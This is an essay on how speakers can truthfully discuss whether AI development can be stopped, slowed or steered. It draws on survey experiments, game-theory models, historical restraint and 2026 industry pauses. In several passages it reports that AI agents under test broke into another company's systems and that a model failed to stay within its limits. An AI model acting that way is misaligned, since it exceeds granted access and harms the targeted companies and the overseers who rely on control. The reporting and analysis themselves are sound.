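The largest body of data on withdrawal comes from *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026). The researchers first analysed survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries, who leaned slightly towards the view that AI replaces more work than it creates. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* gives the average as 3.16 on a five-point scale and dates the data to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. People who saw AI as replacing labour were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers controlled for their politics, background and attitudes to technology.

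Such a correlation could arise because people who are disillusioned with politics expect the worst of everything, including AI. Granulo and colleagues therefore ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. They showed some participants a future in which AI replaces labour and others one in which it creates jobs. The first group reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with AI's future development. Because the experiments compared a gloomy picture with a hopeful one, the gloomy one may have reduced trust and willingness to engage, the hopeful one may have increased them, or both.

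Granulo and colleagues did not test a message saying that the future is open. In LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo suggests that beliefs about AI and jobs "could be changed", for example by telling people that AI's future is not predetermined and that democratic choices can shape it. ScienceBlog writes that people shown an alternative seemed to understand that AI's path isn't predetermined, but that alternative was a future with more jobs, which can sound as settled as one with fewer. A University of Vienna statement says the study did not examine psychological mechanisms, so resignation is only one possible explanation.

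*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, reports a larger survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants read an invented political statement about AI and automation that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and the rest read none. Among those who read none, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

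So bad news about jobs made people want more from politics here, while in the other experiments it made them less willing to take part. Part of the difference may come from what the researchers measured, since a person can want politicians to act without wanting to do anything herself. Another part may come from the pessimistic statement's promise of policies to protect workers, which meant readers learned of a threat and a response to it together. This would fit what researchers believe about efficacy, but neither team tested it.

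The balanced statement called the future uncertain, so it was the closest to a message that the future is open. It raised demand for intervention by 4 points. Yet people who read either the balanced or the optimistic statement were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition on the subject. Perhaps uncertainty seemed like a reason to wait, or perhaps the policies promised in both statements made signing seem unnecessary. Speakers can't assume that saying "nothing is decided yet" will lead people to act. Stated willingness also overstates action, since nearly 43% of participants said they would sign a petition and only about 3% did.

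### When resistance is just disagreement

People may also have thought about the claim that AI cannot be stopped and judged it false, unjust or self-serving. Resisting it for those reasons is not bias, though the explanations above can tempt a speaker to treat an angry audience as a psychological problem.

Many people's views on AI policy follow sensibly from what they think AI does. In the survey behind *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents thought AI replaces workers' skills, lowers employment and wages, and benefits only firms. They favoured taxing it, regulating it and slowing its adoption. Another 33.5% thought AI complements workers' skills, and they preferred policies that help workers adapt. Each group may be wrong about the economics, and some people may have disliked AI first and found reasons later. But it makes sense for anyone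 who believes AI benefits only firms not to welcome it, and being told "you can't stop it" gives them no reason to think AI is good.

Suspicion of the speaker's motives can be just as reasonable. Siebold and colleagues cite the journalist Karen Hao's account of OpenAI, in which executives tell critics who want regulation that slowing down would only let competitors overtake the company. That may be true, but a company that simply wanted to be left alone would say the same thing. People routinely discount what a seller says about a product, and they can distrust the company's claim without deciding whether AI can be stopped.

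Reactance and reasoned disagreement can sound the same to a speaker, and one person can easily feel both. The difference is that reactance makes people care more about the thing under threat. A woman who only thinks the forecast is mistaken has no reason to care more about writing her own letters after hearing it. If she does start to care more, that looks like reactance. A speaker can't measure this in a hall, and is better off assuming that an objection is meant seriously until there is some sign that it isn't, because a gentler tone won't answer a sound objection.

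### The experiment that is missing

Searches of the research literature in October 2026 turned up no experiment that varies how inevitable AI seems and leaves everything else alone. (FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) used experimental surveys to study how to frame AI, which is a matter for choosing how to explain it.)

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Zhang randomly assigned people to read that job-threatening AI would arrive sooner or later. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that those who expected it soon were not significantly more alarmed than those who expected it in the distant future, and did not dramatically revise their expectations or demand new policies. This suggests that giving an audience a nearer date may not alarm them. But the study doesn't show how people react to being told that AI cannot be stopped, because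 a person can believe that something is both decades away and unavoidable.

The phone study would be a good model for the missing experiment. Participants would read the same description of what AI may do and then learn that its adoption is certain, likely or undecided, while a comparison group reads about a country whose choices do not affect them. The researchers would need to ask participants how certain the outcome now seems, how much they like it, and whether they would do anything about it. If they asked only about a petition, people who had come to like the future and people who had given up on it would both decline to sign.

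## Deciding what can truthfully be said about stopping AI

A speaker should not tell people that AI cannot be stopped unless that is true, even if an experiment showed that people stay calm when they hear it. Nobody can check the claim in that form, because it doesn't specify what stopping means or who would do it. One listener may think of ChatGPT disappearing from her phone, and another of a treaty on systems that don't exist yet.

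### The case that it cannot be stopped

The best argument for inevitability is that once one group gains an advantage from a technology, its rivals have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Allan Dafoe made this argument in a February 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, when he directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Historians who reject the idea that technology controls us often say that it merely opens a door. Dafoe agrees, but adds that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

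Dafoe points out that farming spread even though the health and welfare of the median person probably fell for a long time after the agricultural revolution. On this view, competition favours whatever helps a group win, even if nobody likes the result and the group's own members end up worse off. So the argument gives no reason to think that unstoppable AI would be good.

The prize for winning also looks enormous. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, told a Senate hearing that he valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. He called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". He gave the senators no calculation, but companies and governments will pursue a prize of roughly that kind if they believe it exists.

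Much of the knowledge needed to build AI is already public. William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, told senators that AI algorithms are widely published and that anyone can send the software around the world at the press of a button. Even a government that closes a laboratory cannot make people delete every copy of a model they have downloaded. Falling computing costs also make a lasting ban harder. Computer chips have improved predictably for decades, so a calculation that only a giant company can afford today will later be affordable for many smaller ones.

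The last difficulty is verification. If the United States and China agreed to stop training more powerful models, each would want proof that the other had stopped. But a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving ordinary customers, and a government that suspected cheating would be tempted to cheat as well. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. That helps inspectors only while dangerous training needs data centres that large, and better training methods could make smaller ones sufficient.

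Together these points suggest that a permanent, worldwide stop would be very hard, and show that nobody can recall what is already public. They give much less reason to think that nobody can delay the next generation of models by a year or two.

### Strong and weak determinism

The claim that AI cannot be stopped draws on an older, more general view called technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes two versions. In the strong version, technology follows an internal logic and dictates social change. The weak version accepts that society also influences technology but gives more weight to technical momentum.

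Scholars often associate the strong view with Langdon Winner, whose *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examined the idea that technology had slipped out of human control. But in a 1980 essay that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* quotes, Winner wrote that "the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" people introduce a technology. After that, equipment, investment and habit fix the early choices in place. His example was a mechanical tomato harvester, developed by University of California researchers, which suited large farms and eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. When farm workers' representatives sued, many people saw them as enemies of progress. If Winner was right, the claim that AI cannot be stopped could be false now but get closer to the truth each year that people keep building it.

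A later generation of scholars, the social constructivists, studied inventions up close and found many dead ends and people making decisions based on their interests and ideologies. The bicycle, for example, did not have to look the way it does. Dafoe began his doctorate among such scholars at Cornell and thought they had neglected large patterns, such as the steady improvement of chips. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he argued that both sides can be right at different scales. A historian studying a few years sees people choosing, while over centuries competition removes many of the groups that chose badly. He calls this military–economic adaptationism.

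Someone can believe both that very capable AI will exist by the end of the century and that a particular company is free to postpone a model next month. If safety research needs time to catch up, what happens over months rather than decades may determine how dangerous the technology turns out to be.

Dafoe's mechanism also requires that rivals are in contact, that the adopter gains an advantage, and that nobody is strong enough to hold everyone back. The historian Alex Roland, whose *War and Technology* (2016) Jedlička cites, used the same picture of a door to reach the opposite conclusion. People open the door when they invent something, then make a second decision about whether to go through it. The two accounts are compatible if people really can refuse to go through but lose something by refusing, and how much they lose depends on the technology.

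Critics say that talk of inevitability takes away people's sense that they could choose otherwise. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe replied that people who want to change history need an accurate idea of what is possible, so that they can focus on changes that will last. He was working for a company in the AI race at the time, though he had developed the theory years earlier as an academic. His reply is a good reason to find out what can be changed, but it doesn't support speakers who claim inevitability without having done so.

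### When nobody wins the race

The competition argument fits poorly with a technology that may destroy whoever builds it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, explored this case with simple game-theory models. She wrote for people who already feared extinction from AI, many of whom had dismissed slowing it down as hopeless. She tentatively argued that trying to slow some AI research was "probably" right and deserved more thought than it got.

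In her version of an arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a side that has more weapons than the other takes ten units from it. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then supposes that if anybody builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses ten units. Otherwise the arms race goes on as before. On average, you would then get:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
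|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Building alone now leaves you one unit worse off on average, because you pay for the weapons and then have an even chance of gaining ten or losing ten. So your best choice is to match your rival, whether they build or hold back. Two countries in this position could stay out of the race if each trusted the other to do the same.

If we keep Grace's payoffs but vary the chance of disaster, each side should build when that chance is below 45%, do whatever the other side does when it is between 45% and 90%, and never build when it is above 90%. She mentions a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction at 5% to 10%, which is well within the arms-race range, where both sides should build. But in her payoffs, extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction were a hundred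 times as bad, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 1%.

That change makes no difference to a player whose rival is already building. She should still build too unless the danger is above 90%, because in this game a second builder adds no danger and building protects her from defeat. A government that thinks the risk is negligible could therefore lead a terrified one to build. The game supports people who say "they will build it anyway" if they are right about the other side, so much depends on whether they are.

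Grace also tried a more elaborate model, in which two sides divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, the rival spends everything on speed, half of your safety work also protects the rival's AI, and unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom. You do better in this example to put everything into safety and let the rival win, though most people would guess that you should race, because a safer winner is worth more to you than your chance of coming first. Grace thinks these models "probably aren't very good", and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. So a speaker can't honestly treat a competitor's existence as proof that racing makes sense.

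### Technologies that people held back

Grace also argues from history that people leave many valuable technologies alone, or develop them far more slowly than they could. She describes her list of examples as a guess. The examples are most useful when compared by how much anyone stood to gain from developing the technology anyway.

Human cloning is the clearest case of restraint. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued it or the genetic modification of people, and Grace notes that they held back without explicitly coordinating. When a scientist in China used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies, the authorities there imprisoned him. The restraint has lasted, but the temptation was fairly weak. A country that cloned its best engineers would wait more than twenty years for the benefit, while an AI company can win customers within weeks of a release.

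Biologists had more to gain from recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. In the 1970s they agreed to halt some of their own experiments until they had considered the risks. At the Asilomar conference in California they replaced the halt with guidelines that still prohibited certain experiments. The biologists had slowed the work to steer it, and a brief halt was enough for that. A large industry later grew out of the research.

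Governments had about as strong an incentive as possible to build nuclear weapons, and they kept adding to their arsenals for decades despite public opposition. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and the United States and Russia keep far fewer than they did at the height of the Cold War. Grace counts non-proliferation among the world's more impressive feats of coordination. It has lasted more than half a century, though there have been breaches. It has limited a dangerous technology without eliminating it, and it relies on materials that inspectors can track. In AI, the nearest equivalent to those materials would be advanced chips.

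Scientists can choose not to publish new results, even though they can't take back what they have already published. Before the atomic bomb existed, Leo Szilard and other physicists arranged to keep some of their results out of print so that Germany could not use them.

Restraint can also be a mistake. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. One country's regulator held back important research for roughly thirty years. This is strong evidence that delay is possible, and a reason for people who recommend delay to consider the harm it could do.

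Grace was looking for examples of restraint, so her list can't show how often people have tried to hold back a technology and failed. In none of these cases was there a complete and lasting worldwide stop to a technology with potential rewards as large as AI's. But the cases do refute the idea that people always build whatever is valuable and possible.

### The genie in the Senate

Politicians can treat a technology as unstoppable without examining whether it is. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* presents inevitability in the US Senate's six hearings on AI oversight as an idea that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up. That may be right overall, since most of the witnesses came from industry. But Senator Cory Booker said in the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle. Dally, the industry witness who said "The AI genie is already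 out of the bottle", did not testify until the third, so Booker cannot have got the phrase from his testimony.

Dally and Booker were talking about what already exists and how widely it had spread. Saying that nobody can hold back what comes next is a further claim. Sam Altman of OpenAI contrasted two options: giving society time to come to grips with AI, or building a super-powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once". The company builds AI in both options, so he left out the possibility of holding it back.

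Senator Blumenthal's own words about a pause were milder than the paper's "unfeasible". He said "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and hardly anyone to enforce the law. That was a reasonable forecast in 2023, but legislators can change the lack of rules he described, and he chaired the subcommittee whose job was to propose them.

Industry witnesses also warned that the wrong law could do harm. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to reduce risks "without hindering innovation", and Altman asked it not to stop innovation at smaller companies. The paper finds a contradiction between calling AI inevitable and calling it fragile enough to need gentle treatment. The two claims are consistent if American law could slow American companies while AI advanced elsewhere. A witness who holds that view should say so, because it implies that a government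 can slow the companies within its reach.

*Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) describes a second use of the inevitability claim, which is to argue that others must adopt AI now or prepare for developments that are still speculative. In response, the paper presents cases of individuals and groups who resisted AI, refused it, or tried to remake it on their own terms. These are good counterexamples to "everyone will have to use it". They are much weaker evidence that anyone could delay the most powerful systems, since a university can ban chatbots from its writing courses without slowing the laboratories that build those systems.

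### Do the people who warn of extinction say it too?

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that three groups that disagree about nearly everything else also talk, as executives do, as though the path were fixed. They examined one text from each: *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity; a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to accelerate; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harm to marginalised people. In their reading, each text presents the future as predetermined unless people adopt its author's remedy.

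The "unless" weakens the charge of determinism. A doctor who says that an infection will kill the patient unless it is treated is not a fatalist. MIRI calls for an international "off switch", which would be pointless if nobody could stop AI. DAIR holds that refusing to build something can be the right choice, which is close to the opposite of determinism. One text per group is also weak evidence about whole movements.

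The criticism is still partly right. Listeners who are told that the only way out requires "unprecedented global cooperation" (Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary of MIRI) may feel that there is no way out. That warning also leaves out smaller choices, such as delaying one dangerous kind of system or limiting who can use it. Someone who thinks only a global halt would be enough should say so and explain why partial measures would fail, since that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

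Jedlička finds a similar fault in scenarios where humanity loses control gradually. In one, by Kasirzadeh, smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. In another, by Kulveit and colleagues, people lose influence as AI takes over their roles in the economy, culture and politics. Jedlička objects that both show a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition" as each harm makes the next one worse. In practice, people resist by striking, voting, suing and booing. A scenario's author may leave out opposition on purpose to show what would happen without it, but a speaker who retells the scenario as a prediction implicitly assumes that nobody will resist.

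### What companies and governments did in 2026

OpenAI gave both sides of the argument new evidence in 2026. In July, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause affecting its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after the model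 did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests.

The pauses disprove the claim that no leading company would ever pause. But they were short or of unknown length, and OpenAI's own systems had just embarrassed it. A model that ignores its limits endangers the company that sells it, so these decisions don't show that a company would give up a profitable product whose harm falls on other people. Rivals also carried on, and Google announced its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September.

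Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, called for a slower pace in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to only the evaluators on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. As one would expect from Dafoe's argument, each company promised something it could do alone without serious disadvantage and left the pace of development to be settled jointly. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate, for cases where it had no significant lead over a competitor.

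President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in late September. This is good evidence that his government does not intend to slow AI down, but not that a government couldn't, and a different president might choose otherwise. That same week the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. Two governments that want to limit AI would need a channel like this, but setting one up does not commit either to a limit.

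Some people have worked out what a negotiated slowdown might involve. Rodriguez and Cox introduce a podcast interview, recorded in July 2026, about a proposal called Plan A and how the US and China could reach an agreement. They describe "economic growth roughly doubling every year" even under this plan, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. That would not sound slow to most audiences, so a speaker who asks for a slowdown has to say what it would be slower than.

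### Splitting one claim into nine

The claim "AI cannot be stopped" blurs the differences between stopping, slowing and steering AI, and leaves unclear whether one firm, one country or the whole world would act. The table grades the evidence that stopping, slowing and steering advanced AI are each possible.

| | One firm | One country | The world |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | Moderate: OpenAI shelved a release, which is less than ending a line of research | Moderate: countries have shunned human cloning, but the incentives were weaker | Weak: no precedent against incentives this strong |
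| **Slow** | Strong: OpenAI did it in 2026, for weeks | Moderate: one US regulator held back vaccine trials for about thirty years | Weak: governments are talking but have agreed no limit |
| **Steer** | Strong: firms decide what to train and release | Strong: law already changes what firms do | Moderate: nuclear non-proliferation is a partial precedent |

The grade for steering by one country is supported by an example from AI itself, as well as by analogy. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* notes that in 2024 Meta let users opt out of having their data used to train its AI model only if they lived in the European Union, where privacy law protected them. The company and the technology were the same inside and outside the EU, so the law made the difference. The EU is a group of countries, but the same principle applies to a single country.

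"Weak" in the right-hand column means that there is little evidence of success, not that anyone has proved success impossible. The world has never tried to agree on a limit for advanced AI, so the lack of an agreement doesn't show that an attempt would fail. But a speaker can't cite OpenAI's pause to justify a higher rating in that column, because OpenAI needed nobody else's consent and no inspector to check it.

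The grades may also change. A binding agreement between the US and China, with inspections, would raise the two weakest. If powerful models became cheap enough for small groups to train in private, nearly all the grades for stopping and slowing would fall.

Someone who is asked whether AI can be stopped could answer: "Nobody can take back the models people have already downloaded. Companies can delay new ones, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. Governments could order a delay, though the American president says he won't. Nobody knows whether the whole world could agree to stop, because it has never tried."

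## Explaining AI so that human decisions stay visible

Telling people that companies can delay a new model means little if they don't picture a company when they hear "AI". Ordinary talk about AI makes companies easy to overlook. For example, "AI will replace clerks" mentions a technology and the people it will hurt, but not the people who could decide otherwise.

To repair the sentence, a speaker can ask who would have to do something for it to come true. Software doesn't dismiss anybody. Managers at a bank or an insurer buy it, choose which work to give it, and choose what to do with the people who used to do that work. So the speaker might say: "Insurers are buying AI that can process claims, and their managers will decide whether to retrain the clerks who do it now or dismiss them." That is longer and less dramatic, but a clerk who hears it can see two possible outcomes and knows whom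 to ask about them. A writer for iMEdD Lab gives a simpler rule, which is not to make AI the subject of a sentence when it is actually a tool. ("Clerks will be replaced" obeys the rule and still hides the managers.)

The new sentence must also be true. A speaker who doesn't know what insurers are buying can say "employers who adopt AI" instead. The managers also aren't entirely free to choose, because an insurer that keeps every clerk while its rivals cut costs may lose customers. Naming only the managers makes the clerks' jobs seem to depend on one employer's kindness, so it helps to also name those who could set terms for all insurers at once, such as legislators or a trade union.

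### How the FrameWorks Institute would explain AI

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to present social issues, published detailed advice on this in May 2026. It had found that people tend to think of AI as humanity's opponent, acting on its own. They also tend to think of it as objective, and so blame any harm on whoever misused it. Neither belief gives them much reason to ask about the companies that build AI, or to want rules for the industry.

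The FrameWorks Institute advises speakers to begin with how AI works, and defines it as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data". Once people know that AI depends on data, they can ask where the data came from. Next, the speaker should say that AI isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In group sessions, this explanation moved people from talking about a force taking over society to talking about a technology that humans can control. But the institute admits that this explanation can also make AI sound free of human error, so speakers should immediately describe the people involved. Some choose and clean the training data, some design and test the system, and others decide what to use it for and what to do with the results.

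In its policing example, officers use AI to decide where to send patrols, based partly on past arrests in each area. Officers have long patrolled Black neighbourhoods more heavily, and so made more arrests there. The AI then predicts more crime in those neighbourhoods, and the police send still more patrols. A listener can follow each step and see where somebody could have acted differently, for example by leaving out the arrest data or ignoring the prediction.

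The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for campaigners, advises presenting the results of AI as "design choices, not fate" and never leading with stories of an unstoppable force. This may well be wise, but none of the institute's survey messages described AI as unstoppable, so the institute has no experimental evidence of the effect of describing it that way.

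### What the experiments found

The research involved 8,255 Americans, of whom 7,867 took part in three online survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. The rest gave short interviews, joined one of six group discussions, or answered a pilot survey that compared five definitions of AI. In the pilot, understanding improved after people read a definition, and 21% said their idea of AI had changed. But everyone read a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

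In the survey experiments, a control group read nothing. Everyone else read one of 32 short messages, an average of about 225 people per message, and then rated a series of statements. The table shows the effects that the FrameWorks Institute published, as percentage changes relative to the control group. "Marginal" means that chance alone would produce such a difference between 5% and 10% of the time.

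| Message | What changed | Size | Strength of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | Belief that AI is unbiased | Down about 3% in both | Mixed |
| The same two versions | Belief that biased AI causes harm | Up between 2.75% and 7.24% | Mixed |
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | Belief that AI doesn't need humans | Down 4.42% and 6.23% | One significant, one marginal |
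| AI "echoes" society's biases | Belief that biased generative AI causes harm | Up 1.75% | Not significant |
| AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful | Belief that biased generative AI causes harm | Up 6.50% | Significant |
| AI "amplifies" society's biases | Belief that AI is unbiased | Down 3.99% | Significant |
| AI "amplifies" society's biases | Belief that biased AI causes harm | Up 3.57% | Marginal |

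These are small effects, given how closely the questions followed the messages. One group read that AI doesn't work without the people who design, test and use it, then rated statements such as "Humans aren't necessary to develop AI". Their slightly lower agreement may show only that they had paid attention. Because the comparison group read nothing, we also can't tell whether a metaphor caused the change or whether any paragraph about bias would have had the same effect. The two echo messages make a better comparison, since both groups read about bias and only one read about power. The institute also mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. If it compared each of its 32 messages on even five outcomes, about eight of the 160 comparisons would look significant by chance.

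The institute tried many ideas that it doesn't recommend. In interviews it compared AI to steroids, a telescope, a credit score, the plot of a film and a saw cutting grooves. In surveys it tried metaphors of mining and of shredding data and taping it back together, as well as appeals to fairness, rights, the government's responsibility and a better future. It published no list of failures and no figures for these ideas, so they may have failed or done only slightly worse than the ones it recommends. Two results do count as failures. The echo metaphor had no significant effect until the message mentioned power, and the definition alone was not enough to show people that AI can be biased.

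The institute asked people whether it was realistic to think that society could reduce bias in AI, and whether they supported particular laws. It published no effects on either, though these would be the most useful results for a speaker facing a resigned audience. Yet in the toolkit, the institute claims that separating AI from human thinking "reduces fatalism and fear", and that talking about power "increases support for regulation and oversight". The published support for these claims comes from interviews and group discussions, which had no comparison group.

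Nearly all the messages concerned bias, and many mentioned harm to Black, Brown and low-income communities. The toolkit ends by addressing "progressive movements". About 40% of the survey participants leaned Republican, but without separate results for them, a speaker at a conservative meeting can't assume these messages would work there.

### Races, journeys and wars

Metaphors can hide people too. AIhub reported that Stanford researchers asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and found no dominant metaphor in over 12,000 answers. People who discuss AI policy seem to draw on a narrower range. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined some 300,000 words from politicians, civil servants, companies, academics, campaigners and social media users in the European Union, Britain and the United States. The dominant metaphors were a race, a journey, a war and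 a building.

Industry speakers kept to the metaphor of a race, which implies that everyone wants the prize and that the race has already started. Rules can keep the runners honest, but the metaphor leaves no room to ask whether the race should be held, and the public's role is to cheer for its champion. Civil servants preferred the metaphor of a journey. "We're on a journey at the moment," said the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence about using new technology. People can't complain that a journey has gone the wrong way if the speaker hasn't said where it is going.

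Campaigners and academics often talked of war, which needs an enemy. Stone thinks that when they fail to name a convincing one, the public settles on a foreign country and hopes domestic companies will win the race. If he is right, a warning about AI could end up helping the industry. But he studied what people said, and didn't test whether hearing it changed anyone's mind.

Deciding which metaphor a passage contains also takes judgment. Diffusion's *Narrative Frames*, a page about Stone's method, reports agreement between coders of 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It also gives a smaller corpus size, 248,293 words. The general picture is still believable, because Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) reports that other researchers found metaphors of races and wars in the news media, and of journeys and wars in debate over the EU's AI law.

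Stone's claim that companies choose the race metaphor deliberately is weaker, because he infers it from how consistently they use it. Executives may talk about a race because they are in one. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told American senators that companies "race to be the first" while arguing for tests at regular checkpoints. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, accepts that the metaphor can encourage people to follow rules. So a speaker needn't avoid the word "race" when companies really are racing, but should say who entered, who is paying, and who could change the rules or call it off.

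Comparing AI to a flood hides human decisions even more than comparing it to a race, since a race at least has runners. Stone quotes a passage from the European Parliament that describes AI progress as a stream that "surges forward" and "erodes traditional boundaries", so that society must prepare as it would for a natural disaster. He suggests saying instead that the dam may break if governments don't shore up their policies. This gives governments something to do, but it still presents AI progress as happening by itself. It would be plainer to say that companies are releasing new models faster than legislators are writing rules for them.

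### When the data takes the blame

People who build AI disagree about who is responsible for it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined a computer analysis of about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million tweets with 57 interviews of AI professionals, held in 2021 and 2023. When discussing harms such as bias, interviewees most often blamed the data. "There's no such thing as bias in an AI," said one, Paul. Simon, who sells customer-service systems, described AI as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with nobody accountable for the whole. Manish, a developer, disagreed: "We just can't blindly close our eyes and say 'data in, data out.'"

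The researchers recruited volunteers through LinkedIn, so the interviewees can't represent the profession, let alone the public. But their answers show a weakness in the FrameWorks metaphors. If AI merely echoes society, the blame falls on society as a whole, and in practice nobody is held responsible. The institute wants audiences to blame unjust systems rather than the prejudices of individual programmers, and it has a point, since an unprejudiced programmer can train a model on biased records. But some company still chose those records and sold the result. A speaker who says that AI echoes society should also say who picked the data, whether they checked it, and who decided to rely on the model's output.

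### Systems that act outside their instructions

"Identifying patterns in large amounts of data" is a fair description of software that flags fraud, but a much less helpful one of an AI agent, which works through a long task and chooses many of the steps itself. Listeners who have learned only that AI finds patterns will struggle to understand how agents that OpenAI was testing could break into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and may decide that the speaker doesn't know much about AI. The August toolkit's longer definition adds that AI uses its patterns "to make predictions or support decisions", but that doesn't describe an agent breaking into a company's computers either.

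Telling people that AI isn't conscious can seriously mislead them. Some participants in the FrameWorks Institute's group sessions and interviews had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. They were "seemingly reassured" to hear that it has no consciousness. The institute counts this as a success, because it wanted to talk about bias and saw fear of extinction as a misconception that got in the way. But a system can do damage without being conscious. A computer virus, for example, can shut down a hospital. Someone who reassures an audience this way and then warns about losing control of AI has already given them a bad reason to ignore the warning.

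The toolkit also tells speakers never to describe AI as having intentions, motivations or agency. This advice is half right. A speaker who says "the AI wanted to escape" claims to know about its inner life and draws attention away from the company that ran the test. But speakers need active verbs to report what happened, and they can accurately say that an agent searched, copied, sent or broke in without saying what it wanted or felt.

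Audiences may find this hard to take in because they are used to seeing AI as either a tool or a coworker. Anthis and colleagues found that people tend to place AI on a single line between the two. Other researchers treat a system's autonomy and the degree of human involvement as separate questions. An agent can work unsupervised for hours without being a person, and the people who chose not to supervise it remain responsible for that choice.

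### Putting behaviour and responsibility together

An explanation for a general audience in 2026 could go like this:

> "Companies train AI systems on huge amounts of data, and the systems learn patterns from it. Besides answering questions, some of them can now take a goal and work through a long series of steps by themselves, including steps that nobody asked for. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. That is a problem whether or not the agents were conscious. People at OpenAI chose to build those agents, and they decided what to let them access and how closely to watch them. They can decide differently next time, and governments can require them to."

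This wording keeps FrameWorks' starting point of data and patterns, but it names the companies in the first sentence and describes the agents as acting. It holds the developers responsible without implying that they had full control. If a listener finds that contradictory, the speaker can compare the developers to a dog owner, who is responsible for a bite she never ordered because she chose to keep the dog and let it off the lead. The comparison is slightly generous to AI companies, which bring out more capable systems every few months. The wording is new and may alarm people more than the institute's does, so it needs testing before anyone relies on it.

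Listeners also shorten what they hear. Anthis and colleagues suggest that "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation" can turn into "Superintelligence is coming", which excites investors and speeds up the work that the speaker wanted to slow. Their example is Sam Altman, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of slowing AI down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthis and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens, but a speaker can easily guard against it by making the decision-makers the subject of the sentence. For example, "Congress should set rules before any company builds a superintelligence" is much harder to shorten to a forecast.

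## Choosing which risks to talk about

Speakers also have to choose which of AI's dangers to explain, and people who worry about AI disagree about this. Some want to begin with extinction, because it is the worst outcome and often the reason they speak in public. Others want to begin with immediate harms, either because they think these matter more or because they expect audiences to listen. Many would cover both but disagree about which should come first.

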